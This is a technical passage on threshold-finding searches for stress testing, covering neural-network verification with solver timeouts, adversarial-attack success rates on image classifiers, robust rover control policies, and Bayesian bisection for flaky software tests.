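The solver may also reach its one-hour limit for a round with a positive ceiling and no counterexample. The search then counts that ε as unverified and makes it the upper end of the bracket, just as it would after finding a counterexample.

This can mislead a tester, for example when the true threshold is 6.3 and the solver runs out of time on values near it.

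| Round | ε tested | Result | Bracket according to the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | verified | no upper end yet |
| 2 | 2 | verified | no upper end yet |
| 3 | 4 | verified | no upper end yet |
| 4 | 8 | counterexample | 4 to 8 |
| 5 | 6 | timeout | 4 to 6 |
| 6 | 5 | verified | 5 to 6 |

The threshold lies outside the final bracket. The results show only that it is between 5, the largest verified ε, and 8, the smallest ε with a counterexample. A tester should report those two numbers and say that the solver ran out of time at 6.

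The tester can narrow the interval with two searches. The first treats timeouts as failures, as Kim and Luedtke do, and tries to raise the largest verified ε. The second treats timeouts as passes and tries to lower the smallest ε at which a counterexample has been found. In the example, the second search would test 7 next. A timeout at 6 doesn't rule out a quick answer at 7, because a larger set may contain counterexamples that are easier to find.

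Kim and Luedtke's results show how much the verified value can depend on the solver. They trained nine networks to recognise handwritten digits and tested each on ten pictures. The table gives the average largest verified ε for four of the networks and three solving methods.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | One problem per wrong label | One combined problem | Combined problem with extra constraints |
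|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 |
| 300, 200 | 1.60 | 5.45 | 6.28 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5.55 | 6.35 | 7.35 |
| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 0.64 | 2.17 | 3.88 |

For the largest network, the verified ε rises sixfold from the weakest method to the strongest on the same pictures. Its value in the last column is about half that of the smallest network, but this may be because the largest network is harder to verify rather than less robust. For the smallest network, all the methods give 7.23, and those based on the combined problem never reached the time limit, so this value measures the network's robustness to within the width of the final brackets.

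The extra constraints in the last column come from working through the network one layer at a time. A neuron in the first layer adds up pixel values with weights of −1, 0 or 1, and its output depends on whether the sum reaches a cut-off. A perturbation of ℓ1 size ε can change that sum by at most ε. If the sum is further than ε from the cut-off, the neuron can't switch, so the solver can treat its output as fixed. The method then looks for later neurons whose outputs are fixed as a result, and for pairs of neurons that can't produce certain combinations of outputs. As ε grows, fewer neurons stay fixed and the solver has more possibilities to rule out.

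A verified ε also means little unless we know which norm it was measured in. On the network with layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons, the strongest method verified an average ε of 7.35 in the ℓ1 norm and 0.032 in the ℓ∞ norm. A perturbation within the ℓ1 limit can turn seven pixels from black to white. The ℓ∞ limit stops any pixel from changing by more than 0.032, but all 784 pixels can change at once, by a total of up to about 25.

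Timeouts are common on larger networks too. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) used verifiers that start with a quick approximation. The verifier calculates a region that is certain to contain every output the network could produce for the allowed pictures. If every point in the region gives the right label, the network passes. Otherwise, the verifier may have found a real counterexample or raised a false alarm about an output the network never produces.

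After a false alarm, the verifier picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is negative and one where it isn't. Each case needs less approximation. Once the verifier has split on every neuron, no approximation is left and the answer is exact. But even the smallest network in the study has 512 neurons, so this could in principle take 2⁵¹² cases.

The quick approximation is useful for bisection even without splitting. Zhang and colleagues assume that a larger set of possible outputs always gives a larger approximate region. If so, a verifier that approves the network at one ε also approves it at every smaller ε. This monotonicity lets bisection find the largest ε that the verifier can approve. That ε is never above the true threshold, but it may be well below it.

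Zhang and colleagues used bisection to choose difficult test problems. For each image, they searched for an ℓ∞ perturbation size ε between 0 and 16/255, starting at 8/255. If the verifier answered without splitting, they raised ε after a pass or lowered it after a counterexample. They stopped at the first ε that needed splitting.

With 1,000 seconds per problem, the baseline verifier answered 276 of the 690 problems. The new method answered 539 by first examining the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. These rates would probably be higher on problems chosen at random, but a threshold search converges on similarly difficult problems near the threshold. Well below the threshold, the verifier can often prove safety quickly, and well above it, counterexamples tend to be plentiful.

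### The same argument for control policies

Kraske and colleagues apply the same nested-set argument to control policies. Their stress level, δ, is the largest allowed error in any probability in the model of the policy's sensors. A policy passes if its worst-case loss of reward stays within the tester's limit.

The Robust Interval Search algorithm first calculates the policy's expected reward with the assumed sensor model. For each δ it tests, it then calculates the lowest expected reward that any allowed model could produce.

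Robust Interval Search changes ordinary bisection in one respect. If the loss at some δ exactly equals the limit, the search counts that δ as a pass and continues upwards. Programs that use bisection to solve an equation often stop at such an exact solution, but here the loss may stay at the limit over a range of δ, and the tester wants the largest δ that passes.

Both of the algorithm's guarantees, *soundness* (the returned δ passes) and *convergence* (it lies within the tolerance of the largest passing δ), assume that the program calculates the worst-case reward exactly. The software that Kraske and colleagues tested approximates it to within 10⁻⁷. The loss can exceed the limit only by about that much, but the error in δ may be larger than the tolerance, because a tiny error in the reward can change the computed threshold a lot where the loss barely changes with δ.

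The search also depends on whether the sensor error can change during a mission. In the *sticky* version, the worst-case sensor model may depend on the true state and the machine's action, but it stays the same throughout the mission. In the *non-sticky* version, it may also depend on the mission's history so far. For a policy with finite memory, Kraske and colleagues prove that the error can depend on the policy's current memory instead of the full history, which makes the calculation manageable.

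A simplified rover mission shows the difference. A patch of sand is safe to cross if its grains are large and smooth or small and angular, and the four combinations of size and texture are equally likely. The rover measures size and then texture, and each reading is right 99 per cent of the time. The rover then crosses the sand or drives around it. Crossing safe sand earns a reward of 1, driving around earns 0.9, and getting stuck earns 0.

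The rover judges the sand correctly if both readings are right or both are wrong, because two errors cancel out. If each reading is right with probability p, the rover judges correctly with probability q = p² + (1 − p)². Averaged over safe and unsafe sand, its expected reward is (q + 0.9)/2. With p = 0.99, q is 0.9802 and the expected reward is 0.9401.

If the tester accepts a 10 per cent loss, the reward may fall to 0.8461, so q may fall to 0.7922. In the sticky version, the worst model gives both sensors the lowest accuracy allowed. Solving p² + (1 − p)² = 0.7922 gives p = 0.8822, so the threshold is δ = 0.99 − 0.8822 = 0.1078.

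In the non-sticky version, the worst model is more damaging because its texture sensor is almost always accurate when the size reading is wrong, so the errors rarely cancel. The study sets a minimum probability of 0.01 for each reading, so the texture reading is wrong only 1 per cent of the time in that case. This gives q = p² + 0.01(1 − p), and the threshold falls to δ = 0.1006. Both thresholds match the values Kraske and colleagues' software computed.

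The non-sticky threshold can't be higher than the sticky one, because every fixed error is also allowed when errors may vary. A tester can therefore use the non-sticky threshold as a safe lower estimate of the sticky one. Finding it also often takes much less computation. On a small game lasting six steps, the sticky search ran out of memory, while the non-sticky search took about a hundredth of a second.

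The same rover also shows why the test has to cover errors *up to* δ. Suppose the tester instead lowers the accuracy of both sensors by exactly δ. The rover passes up to δ = 0.1078, fails from there until δ = 0.8722, and then passes again. At δ = 0.98, each sensor is right only 1 per cent of the time, so both readings are nearly always wrong and the errors cancel. A bisection that started with 0 and 0.98 would get two passes and have no bracket. The rover still fails the worst-case test at 0.98, because the allowed models include one in which the first sensor is nearly always wrong and the second nearly always right.

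In a fuller version of the mission, the rover moves around a grid of 15 cells, and Kraske and colleagues accept a 20 per cent loss. The non-sticky search returns δ = 0.2, so the rover can tolerate sensors that are right only 79 per cent of the time instead of 99. In 10,000 simulated runs with the worst-case model, the extra errors made the rover take the longer route more often when the sand was safe, but it still arrived. Nearly all the harm came from runs in which it drove into unsafe sand.

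A policy may pass at δ = 1, the largest possible error. In one benchmark, where a robot looks for valuable rocks, even the worst sensor model reduces the reward by only 35 per cent, so a tester who accepts a 45 per cent reduction gets δ = 1 as the result.

### When the search for a counterexample is incomplete

Exact verifiers are too slow for many networks, so testers often use an *attack*, a program that searches for a counterexample by repeatedly adjusting the picture. If the attack finds one, the classifier certainly fails at that ε. If it finds none, there may be no counterexample, or the attack may have missed one.

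As a result, measured results can violate monotonicity even though the true answers are always monotonic. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, found several examples. They kept the ℓ1 limit fixed and added a cap on how much any single number in the picture could change. The cap is the stress level, because a higher cap allows every perturbation that a lower one does, and others.

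One experiment attacked a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on 700 photographs that the classifier labelled correctly. It compared a cap of 64/255 with no cap.

| Runs of the attack | Success with a cap of 64/255 | Success with no cap | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.71% | 88.71% | 4 |
| 5 | 94.43% | 92.43% | 2 |

The attack did better with the cap, even though removing the cap cannot reduce the number of counterexamples. Shirian and colleagues explain that the cap changes the shape of the search space, so an attack with a limited number of steps may do better in the smaller set. Repeating the attack halved the gap, which supports this explanation, because extra runs should narrow a gap caused by a limited search.

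A tester can correct part of the error without more runs, because every perturbation that worked with the cap is also allowed without it. After five runs, the attack had defeated the classifier on 661 photographs with the cap and 647 without, so the correct figure without the cap is at least 661. More generally, a counterexample of size s shows that the system fails the worst-case test for every ε of s or more, so a tester should record every counterexample with its size and reuse it for all larger sets.

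The error can be much larger than 4 points. On another image classifier, ViT-B/16, the same attack succeeded on 63.50 per cent of photographs with no cap, 78.75 per cent with a cap of 32/255 and 67.25 per cent with a cap of 4/255. Shirian and colleagues wanted the tightest cap that kept at least 95 per cent of the success rate without a cap. They chose 4/255, since 67.25 is higher than 63.50, but they point out that this is only 85 per cent of the best rate they measured. With 78.75 per cent as the reference, the required rate would have been 74.8 per cent, and 4/255 would not have qualified. A weak attack at the reference level can therefore shift the threshold even if the attack works well at every other level.

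If the attack misses a counterexample during a bisection over ε, the search records a pass. Suppose the true threshold is 3, the range is 0 to 16, and the attack misses at 8. The search then discards everything below 8 and ends with a bracket at 8 or above. The system does fail at the upper end of that bracket, but it can also fail at the lower end, so the tester has learned only that the threshold is no higher than the upper end. Running the attack several times at each midpoint makes such misses less likely but can't rule them out.

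An attack gives a reliable upper limit on the threshold, and a verifier gives a reliable lower limit even if it sometimes runs out of time. Kim and Luedtke note that an earlier method for binarized networks was good at finding counterexamples but couldn't prove that none existed, whereas the strength of their own method is in proving this. A tester who has both tools can run the attack first, since it usually takes less time, and use the verifier only for values of ε at which the attack finds nothing.

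The attack has to search again at each stress level. Shirian and colleagues also tried clipping the largest changes in a finished perturbation to fit under the cap. On 4,750 small images, with a cap of 16/255, the clipped perturbations succeeded 46.72 per cent of the time, compared with 92.21 per cent when the same attack searched under the cap from the start. With a different attack, the figures were 3.83 and 91.94 per cent. A tester who found one counterexample and tested only reduced versions of it could badly overestimate the threshold.

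### Where the answer changes along one line

In a line test, the tester starts at the original picture and moves in a fixed direction. The stress level is the distance travelled, and each test checks only the picture at that exact distance. Line tests are useful for studying a specific disturbance, such as a known camera fault, and the tester needs only the classifier's label.

A line test at distance 4 doesn't include the picture at distance 2, so the nested-set argument doesn't apply. The line may cross a band where the classifier fails and then reach pictures it labels correctly. For example, the label might be wrong from distance 1.9 to 2.6, right from 2.6 to 6.5, and wrong beyond that. Bisection between 0 and 8 would miss the band and converge to 6.5.

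A classifier is monotone along every line from the original picture exactly when the straight path from the original to any correctly labelled picture contains only correctly labelled pictures. Linear classifiers have this property because they compare weighted sums of the pixel values. The difference between two such sums changes at a constant rate along a line, so once a wrong label's sum exceeds the right label's, it stays higher. In a neural network with hidden layers, the difference between two labels' scores can rise and then fall, so the right label can score highest again farther along the line.

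Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) gave an early procedure for measuring the distance to the first change of label in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*. They test at distances α, 2α, 3α and so on until the label changes. If it first changes at the 24th step, they bisect between the 23rd and the 24th. They report the upper end of the final bracket, where the classifier has given the wrong label.

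The scan accounts for most of the tests. With steps of 0.1 and a change at 2.34, the scan takes 24 tests, and bisecting the last step to a width of 0.001 takes seven more. The scan can miss a failure band narrower than its step, but each test needs only one label from the classifier, so a tester can usually run a much finer scan here than with a solver that takes an hour per answer.

If the classifier never fails in the chosen direction, the scan might continue indefinitely. Cheng and colleagues suggest choosing a direction that points from the original towards a picture with a different label. The label must then change before the scan reaches that picture.

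They use a shorter procedure when they already know the distance in a very similar direction. They start at that distance and move outwards in steps of 1 per cent if the label is still right, or inwards if it is wrong, until the label changes. They then bisect the last step. This avoids most of the scan, and it works if a small change in direction changes the distance only slightly, which they say is usually the case.

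The shorter procedure finds a label change near the starting distance, which may not be the first on the line. If it starts at 6.6 in the example, it moves inwards, reaches a correct label after two steps and returns 6.5, although the classifier already fails at 1.9. A tester who wants the first failure therefore has to scan outwards from the original picture. The distance to the first change can also jump from 1.9 to 6.5 if a slight turn of the line makes it miss the region between 1.9 and 2.6.

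Even a perfect scan measures only one direction, but the worst-case threshold is the shortest distance to a wrong label in any direction. If a scan finds a wrong label at a distance of 1.9, the threshold is at most 1.9, and it could be smaller.

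## Software tests that fail by chance: searching with noisy answers

A classifier with fixed weights gives the same picture the same label every time, but many driving simulators and software tests are flaky, meaning that they can give different results when the same test is repeated. Programmers often use bisection to find the *culprit*, the change that broke a test. A program's history is a numbered list of versions, each made by one change to the code. If the test passed on version 0 and fails on version 400, one of the 400 changes between them is the culprit. Linus Torvalds appears to have written the first version of git bisect, a command that runs this search, in 2005, according to *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023).

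In this search, a version's position in the software's history takes the place of the stress level. If one change introduced the bug and nobody has fixed it since, every version before that change should pass and every version from that change onward should fail. The order is known and there is one change point, so the only difficulty is that a flaky test sometimes gives the wrong result.

### One wrong answer is enough

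Suppose each run gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, whether the right answer is a pass or a fail. Finding one change among 400 takes up to nine steps, and the search succeeds only if every answer is right. The chance of nine right answers in a row is 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent.

The table shows how much it helps to repeat the test at each step and go with the majority.

| Runs per step | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all nine go right | Total runs |
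|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 39% | 9 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 77% | 27 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 93% | 45 |
| 7 | 0.27% | 98% | 63 |

A tester can reach the 93 per cent with fewer runs by moving on as soon as three runs give the same result. That takes about 3.3 runs per step on average, or 30 in all.

A search with a single wrong answer always ends at the version that gave it or the one just after. If version 200, the first one tested, should pass but fails by chance, the search moves to earlier versions, which all pass, and ends at change 200. If version 200 should fail but passes by chance, the later versions all fail and the search ends at change 201. Rerunning the last passing version and the first failing one is therefore a good way to catch a mistake.

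*bayesian bisection* (2024), an engineer's account, describes a test that failed so rarely that ten steps of bisection would have taken about four days. If a version that had passed was later found to be bad, the engineer would have to doubt every earlier pass and restart on a smaller range. The account therefore turns to a method that can reuse earlier results.

### Keeping every answer

After each run, a *noisy binary search* lowers the probability assigned to half the changes instead of discarding them. The standard version uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities with each new result. With a 10 per cent error rate, it works as follows.

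1. Give every change a probability of being the culprit. If nothing favours one change over another, make the probabilities equal.
2. Add up the probabilities from the oldest change onwards, and test the version where the total is closest to one half.
3. If the test fails, multiply the probabilities of that change and all earlier ones by 0.9, and those of all later changes by 0.1. If it passes, swap the two factors.
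4. Divide all the probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until one change reaches the required probability, such as 95 per cent.

The factors in step 3 are the chances of seeing that result. If the culprit is at or before the tested version, the test correctly fails 90 per cent of the time. If the culprit comes later, the test fails by mistake 10 per cent of the time.

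The table follows a search among eight changes. The culprit is change 6, and the first answer is wrong.

| Run | Version tested | Result | Changes 1 and 2 (each) | Change 3 | Change 4 | Change 5 | Change 6 | Changes 7 and 8 (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 4 | fail (wrong) | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
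| 2 | 2 | pass | 4.2% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 3 | pass | 0.8% | 7.0% | 63.3% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 4 | pass | 0.2% | 2.2% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 5 | pass | 0.04% | 0.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 6 | 6 | fail | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 68.5% | 7.6% |

In the second update, for example, changes 1 and 2 each drop from 22.5 to 2.25 per cent, changes 3 and 4 each drop from 22.5 to 20.25 per cent, and the later changes each drop from 2.5 to 2.25 per cent. The new values sum to 54 per cent, and dividing each by 0.54 gives the row in the table.

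Ordinary bisection would stop after run 3 and identify change 4 as the cause. The Bayesian search gives change 4 a probability of only 63 per cent, so it tests version 4 again. This time the test passes, which exactly cancels the evidence from the earlier failure. By run 6 the change actually at fault is much more probable than any other, though the search needs more runs to reach 95 per cent.

With an error rate of zero, the factors become 1 and 0, and the method becomes ordinary bisection. *Flake-Aware Culprit Finding* (Dorward, Johnston and colleagues, 2021) uses this to explain that one false result ruins a bisection because no later evidence can raise a change's probability once it reaches zero.

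Horstein described this idea in 1963 as a way to send messages over a noisy channel. In 1974, Burnashev and Zigangirov worked out how many runs it needs if every answer has the same error rate. Waeber, Frazier and Henderson (Shane Henderson, not the Google engineer) studied a continuous version in 2013, in which the threshold can be any value in an interval, such as a speed. They showed that the search converges geometrically, like noise-free bisection, but more slowly.

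### How few runs could be enough

Information theory limits how fast any such search can be. Identifying one of 400 equally likely positions takes log₂ 400, or 8.64, bits of information, and a noise-free pass/fail answer provides at most one bit.

A noisy answer carries less. Its uncertainty is measured by the binary entropy function,

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

Before a run, the result is uncertain by at most one bit. With a 10 per cent error rate, a tester who knew the right answer would still have H(0.1), or 0.47 bits, of uncertainty about what the test would report. Each run therefore gives at most 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the culprit's position. Identifying one of 400 positions takes log₂ 400 = 8.64 bits, so the search needs about 8.64/0.53, or 16 runs.

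Sixteen runs are not enough for high confidence, because the formula leaves out smaller terms that matter at this scale. Burnashev and Zigangirov's method finds one of n positions, with a chance δ of ending at the wrong one, in an average of at most

(1/C) × [log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − e)/e)]

runs, where e is the error rate and C = 1 − H(e). For 400 positions, a 10 per cent error rate and a 7 per cent chance of a wrong result, this gives about 29 runs. Majority voting with early stopping takes 30, so the guaranteed saving is tiny. The 29 is an upper bound and the search may do better, but a tester with a few hundred positions loses little by using the simpler method.

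Knowing where the culprit is likely to be can shorten the search further. For *BISCEPTER*, Gao, Wüst and colleagues (2026) collected 8,172 bug reports from the GCC compiler, the Linux kernel and the MariaDB database. Averaged over the three projects, half of the culprits were in the newest 0.69 per cent of the history. Their tool starts with probabilities based on where past culprits were found and tests the version that splits the probability in half. After a few steps it returns to ordinary midpoints, because past bugs are little help in identifying which of the last hundred or so changes is to blame.

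This reduced the average search from 17.12 tests to 12.73. Gao and colleagues assumed that every answer was right and simulated the searches from the recorded culprits, so the saving comes entirely from the starting probabilities. In one GCC search with 172,573 candidates, the first test left 1,327, compared with 86,286 for an ordinary midpoint test.

A misleading history makes the search slower. One GCC bug reported in 2020 came from a change made in 2013, and the tool used its first six tests to rule out recent changes. It needed 21 tests, while ordinary bisection needed 17. A tester could similarly start a threshold search near the threshold of an earlier model. If answers are noisy, every stress level should get at least a small starting probability, because later answers can't raise a probability of zero.

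### When answers get less reliable near the threshold

The discussion so far has assumed that every version has the same error rate. In a stress test, the answers usually become less reliable near the threshold. A car driving far too fast crashes on almost every run, but at the speed where it crashes half the time, a single run is no more informative than a coin toss. Two neighbouring speeds may have failure probabilities of 49.9 and 50.1 per cent, and telling them apart would take hundreds of thousands of runs.

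Karp and Kleinberg proposed a model in 2007 that avoids this demand. The tester has n stress levels with unknown failure probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, which never decrease as stress increases. The tester chooses a target probability τ and a margin ε (here a difference in probability, not the size of a perturbation). The search must find two neighbouring levels whose failure probabilities span some value between τ − ε and τ + ε. With τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, any neighbouring pair in which at least one level has a failure probability between 40 and 60 per cent qualifies. If the response curve jumps from 0 to 1, the two levels on either side of the jump also qualify.

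The margin limits the error in failure probability but not the error in stress level. If the failure probability rises from 40 to 60 per cent between 15 and 25 m/s, a search with this margin may return any speed in that range.

Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, found the smallest number of runs that this problem needs, apart from lower-order terms. The hardest case is a curve in which every level below the threshold fails with probability τ − ε and every level above it with probability τ + ε. The information that one run can provide is then

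C(τ, ε) = max over q of [H((1 − q)(τ − ε) + q(τ + ε)) − (1 − q)H(τ − ε) − qH(τ + ε)],

where q is the probability that the tested level is above the threshold. The first term is the uncertainty about the result before the run. The other two are the uncertainty that would remain if the tester knew which side of the threshold the level was on. For τ = 0.5, the best q is 0.5, and the formula reduces to 1 − H(0.5 − ε).

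With a margin of 0.1, each run gives 1 − H(0.4), or 0.029 bits. Finding the threshold among 400 levels requires 8.64 bits, so it takes 8.64/0.029, or about 300 runs, compared with 16 when every answer is 90 per cent reliable.

For small margins, the number of runs is roughly 2τ(1 − τ) ln n / ε². Halving the margin from 0.1 to 0.05 quadruples the number of runs to about 1,200, but making the grid of stress levels a hundred times finer at the original margin adds only about 230. The choice of margin therefore matters more than the spacing of the levels. A target of 10 per cent takes about a third as many runs as a target of 50 per cent with the same margin, because results vary less when failures are rare. But a margin of 4 percentage points is coarse for a 10 per cent target, since it allows any failure rate from 6 to 14 per cent.

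Gretta and Price's algorithm spends most of its runs on a Bayesian search that treats the curve as if it were the hardest case. For τ = 0.5, it multiplies the probabilities on one side of the tested level by 1 + 2ε and those on the other by 1 − 2ε. With a margin of 0.1, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8. (In the example with eight changes, they were 1.8 and 0.2 after dividing by the sum, if the two halves were equally likely.)

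The level that is most probable when the search ends isn't always a good answer, because real failure probabilities may be much closer to the target than the search assumes. If many levels have failure probabilities near 50 per cent, the search may drift among them without settling on one. Gretta and Price proved that a certain share of the levels it visits are still acceptable. They sort the visited levels, pick some at regular intervals, and run a second, much smaller search on those. They then use extra runs to check the candidates it returns.

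They compared this with plain repetition and with Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms, using a margin of 0.1 and a success rate of about 85 per cent. Their method beat plain repetition once there were more than about 1,000 levels, and needed 2.3 times fewer runs with a billion levels. Plain repetition beat both of Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms. In one test with 1,000 levels, one of those two algorithms needed more than 2.9 million runs, while all the other methods needed fewer than 6,000.

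For 400 levels, 300 runs is too low an estimate. In the hardest case, majority voting needs about 105 runs at each of nine levels, or roughly 950 in total, to succeed 85 per cent of the time. Gretta and Price's method starts to need fewer runs than majority voting only at about 1,000 levels, so at 400 it probably needs at least as many. In their experiments, 28 per cent of the runs went to the second search, which the leading term of the formula leaves out.

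Most real curves are easier than the hardest case, because tests at levels far from the threshold give reliable answers. Gretta and Price's algorithm doesn't take full advantage of this, which they list as an open problem. A tester using repetition can take advantage of it by stopping early at levels where the first few runs all agree. *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses Gretta and Price's algorithm to estimate the median of an unknown distribution from yes/no answers.

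### Finding broken changes at Google

Google keeps much of its code in one shared repository, where running every test on every change is impractical. Its testing system runs each test only at selected versions, so when a test fails, any relevant change since it last passed could be the cause. Henderson and colleagues built a Bayesian search called Flake Aware Culprit Finding (FACF) to identify the change responsible.

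FACF treats a pass as completely reliable but assumes that a failure can be wrong, for example because another program on the same machine slowed the test down. It also allows for the possibility that there is no culprit and the original failure was a fluke.

Suppose there are eight suspect changes, each of the nine possibilities starts with a probability of 1/9, and a good version fails by chance 20 per cent of the time. A failure at version 4 leaves the first four probabilities as they are and multiplies the other five by 0.2. After rescaling, changes 1 to 4 have a probability of 20 per cent each and the other possibilities 4 per cent each. If version 4 passes instead, changes 1 to 4 drop to zero and the other five possibilities rise to 20 per cent each.

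One-sided errors also reduce the number of repeat runs needed, because a pass shows that the version is good, so the tester only has to rerun failures. If good versions fail by chance 10 per cent of the time, three runs reduce the error at each step to 0.1 per cent. All nine steps would then be right at least 99 per cent of the time, with no more than 27 runs. With errors in both directions, 45 runs gave only a 93 per cent chance of this.

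Google's production system assigns higher starting probabilities to changes in files closely connected to the test, and it uses the test's history to estimate the chance that there is no culprit. For a very flaky test, it often begins by rerunning the version that failed.

Henderson and colleagues compared FACF with bisection on 13,600 test breakages, of which about 60 per cent had a real culprit and the rest were flukes. To check whether a change was the culprit, they reran the test many times at that change and at the version before it. They repeated the check 17 hours later, in case the failure depended on the time or on something outside the code.

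Every version of FACF was more accurate than every version of bisection, even those that reran failures. When there was a real culprit, the production version of FACF found it about 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 96.1 per cent for bisection with one run per step. FACF therefore made about a third fewer errors, or roughly 110 fewer wrong results among some 8,000 breakages. Single-run bisection presumably did so well because most of these tests rarely failed by chance. If a test fails by chance 1 per cent of the time, for example, a search that tests four good versions gets all four right 96 per cent of the time.

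FACF's larger benefit came when there was no culprit. It was then far more accurate than bisection and used slightly fewer test runs than the single-run version, which cannot conclude that the original failure was a fluke. Over the whole dataset, single-run bisection used the fewest test runs, and the production version of FACF came second, ahead of bisection with reruns. The comparison may favour FACF somewhat, because the breakages came from a production system that already used it.

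Counting only test runs also leaves out the time needed to build each version. Dorward and colleagues warn that FACF tests more different versions than bisection with reruns, so it may be slower overall when building a version takes much longer than running the test. Changing the speed in a simulator usually takes almost no time, but a tester who has to retrain a model or rebuild a physical test track for each new level may prefer to repeat runs at fewer levels.

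FACF assumes that passes are reliable, which is wrong for bugs that show up only occasionally. In the case *bayesian bisection* describes, a failure is firm evidence of a bug, but a pass may be luck. If a bug makes a test fail on 5 per cent of runs, the tester needs 59 passes in a row to reduce the chance of missing it to below 5 per cent. Testers looking for the level at which an AI system starts to fail occasionally have the same problem.

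### When the failure rates are unknown

The methods above need an error rate or a margin, but a tester often knows only that something has become worse. *Git Bayesect* (2026) describes an open-source tool, git bayesect, for finding the change responsible. One of its examples is a machine-learning pipeline whose pass rate on an evaluation fell from 95 to 75 per cent.

The tool assumes one unknown failure rate before the change and another after it. For each possible culprit, it splits the results into those from before and after that change, then calculates the probability of each group's results, averaged over all the failure rates the group might have. A *Beta distribution*, which describes beliefs about an unknown probability, makes this average easy to compute. If every failure rate is equally likely at the start, the probability of a particular sequence with y failures and m passes is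 y! m!/(y + m + 1)!.

Suppose a tester runs an evaluation ten times on each of three versions. The oldest never fails, the middle one fails once and the newest fails four times. Performance dropped either before or after the middle version.

- If it happened before, the old group has no failures in 10 runs and the new group has five in 20. The probability of these results is 1/11 × 1/325,584, or about 2.8 in 10 million.
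- If it happened after, the old group has one failure in 20 runs and the new group has four in 10. The probability is 1/420 × 1/2,310, or about 10.3 in 10 million.

If the two explanations were equally likely at the start, the second is now 3.7 times as probable as the first, which gives it a probability of 79 per cent. The tester did not need to estimate either failure rate first.

To choose the next version to test, git bayesect calculates how much uncertainty would remain after a pass and after a failure, and picks the version with the lowest expected uncertainty. This is better than always testing near the median when one kind of result is more informative than the other. However, it looks only one step ahead, and *Git Bayesect* gives a small example in which planning two steps ahead does better. Users can also give more weight to changes with suspicious file names or descriptions, using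 commands listed on the *git bayesect* page of PyPI, the public index of Python software.

Finding the change that lowered a test's pass rate from 95 to 75 per cent takes many runs. Even if the tester knew both rates, each run would provide at most 0.062 bits of information, so finding the culprit among 400 changes would take about 140 runs, not counting the smaller terms in the estimate. A tester who doesn't know the rates needs more runs.

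An evaluation that produces a score may need fewer runs than one that produces only a pass or a fail. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) notes that turning a noisy number into a yes/no answer loses information, but leaves a search that uses the full number to future work. A tester who turns scores into passes and fails can reduce errors by choosing the pass mark carefully. Ocariza, in *On the Effectiveness of Bisection in Performance Regression Localization*, gives the example of a program whose average response time rose from 82.3 to 87.0 nanoseconds, while the standard deviation rose from 0.42 to 1.59. If the times follow a normal distribution, a pass mark halfway between the averages passes about 7 per cent of the slow runs. With a pass mark of 83.3, about 1 per cent of the slow runs pass and about 1 per cent of the runs at the original speed fail.

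Git bayesect is better suited to finding the update that made an AI system worse than to stress testing. It assumes that the failure rate jumps once, from one constant value to another. If failures become gradually more common as the stress rises, there is no jump, but the tool will still report one somewhere along the slope.

### Errors that occur together

The calculations so far assume that errors are independent, meaning that a wrong answer on one run doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong. A network outage can break this assumption by spoiling every run for several minutes. If all the runs are wrong together at 2 per cent of steps, a nine-step search will get every step right only 83 per cent of the time, even with unlimited repeats at each step. A Bayesian search that treats five failures during one outage as independent evidence will assign far too high a probability to its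 conclusion.

In ordinary software, test failures often share a cause. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) examined 810 flaky tests and found that 75 per cent belonged to clusters of tests that tended to fail together. The clusters averaged 13.5 tests each, and the main causes were network problems and unstable external services. The study looked at different tests failing at the same time, not at one test failing several times in a row, but a long enough outage would cause both.

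Immediate reruns can therefore be misleading. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 35,634 builds whose results changed when developers reran them. In 29 per cent of these, the first rerun gave the same result as the original, and in extreme cases the result changed only after 20 reruns. Independent errors would also produce some such cases, so the figures don't prove that the errors were linked. Still, a tester can easily reduce the risk of being misled by spreading repeats over several hours or machines, or by alternating between stress levels instead of finishing all the runs at one level before starting the next.

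Some searches are designed for linked errors. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) analyses one that keeps checking whether the answer is still inside the current bracket and goes back a step if the check fails. The analysis assumes a limit on how often errors occur during the search, but does not require them to be independent.

### More than one change point

Noisy binary search also assumes that the response curve is monotone. Ocariza points out that this assumption can fail even for ordinary software bugs, since a bug may be fixed and later reintroduced. If the search gives a 99 per cent probability that a particular change caused the failure, that figure assumes there was only one change point.

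In the earlier example with a failure band from 0.30 to 0.35, a Bayesian search will very likely miss the band, as bisection does, and finish near 0.70 with high confidence.

But if the search happens to test inside the band, it can produce evidence that ordinary bisection can't. Ten failures out of ten at 0.32 and ten passes out of ten at 0.50 would be almost impossible for a monotone system with independent errors. Under the update rule, the contradiction counts as chance error and the search continues, so the tester has to look for it in the record of runs.

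## Explosives tests and AI agents' task lengths: finding a 50 per cent point

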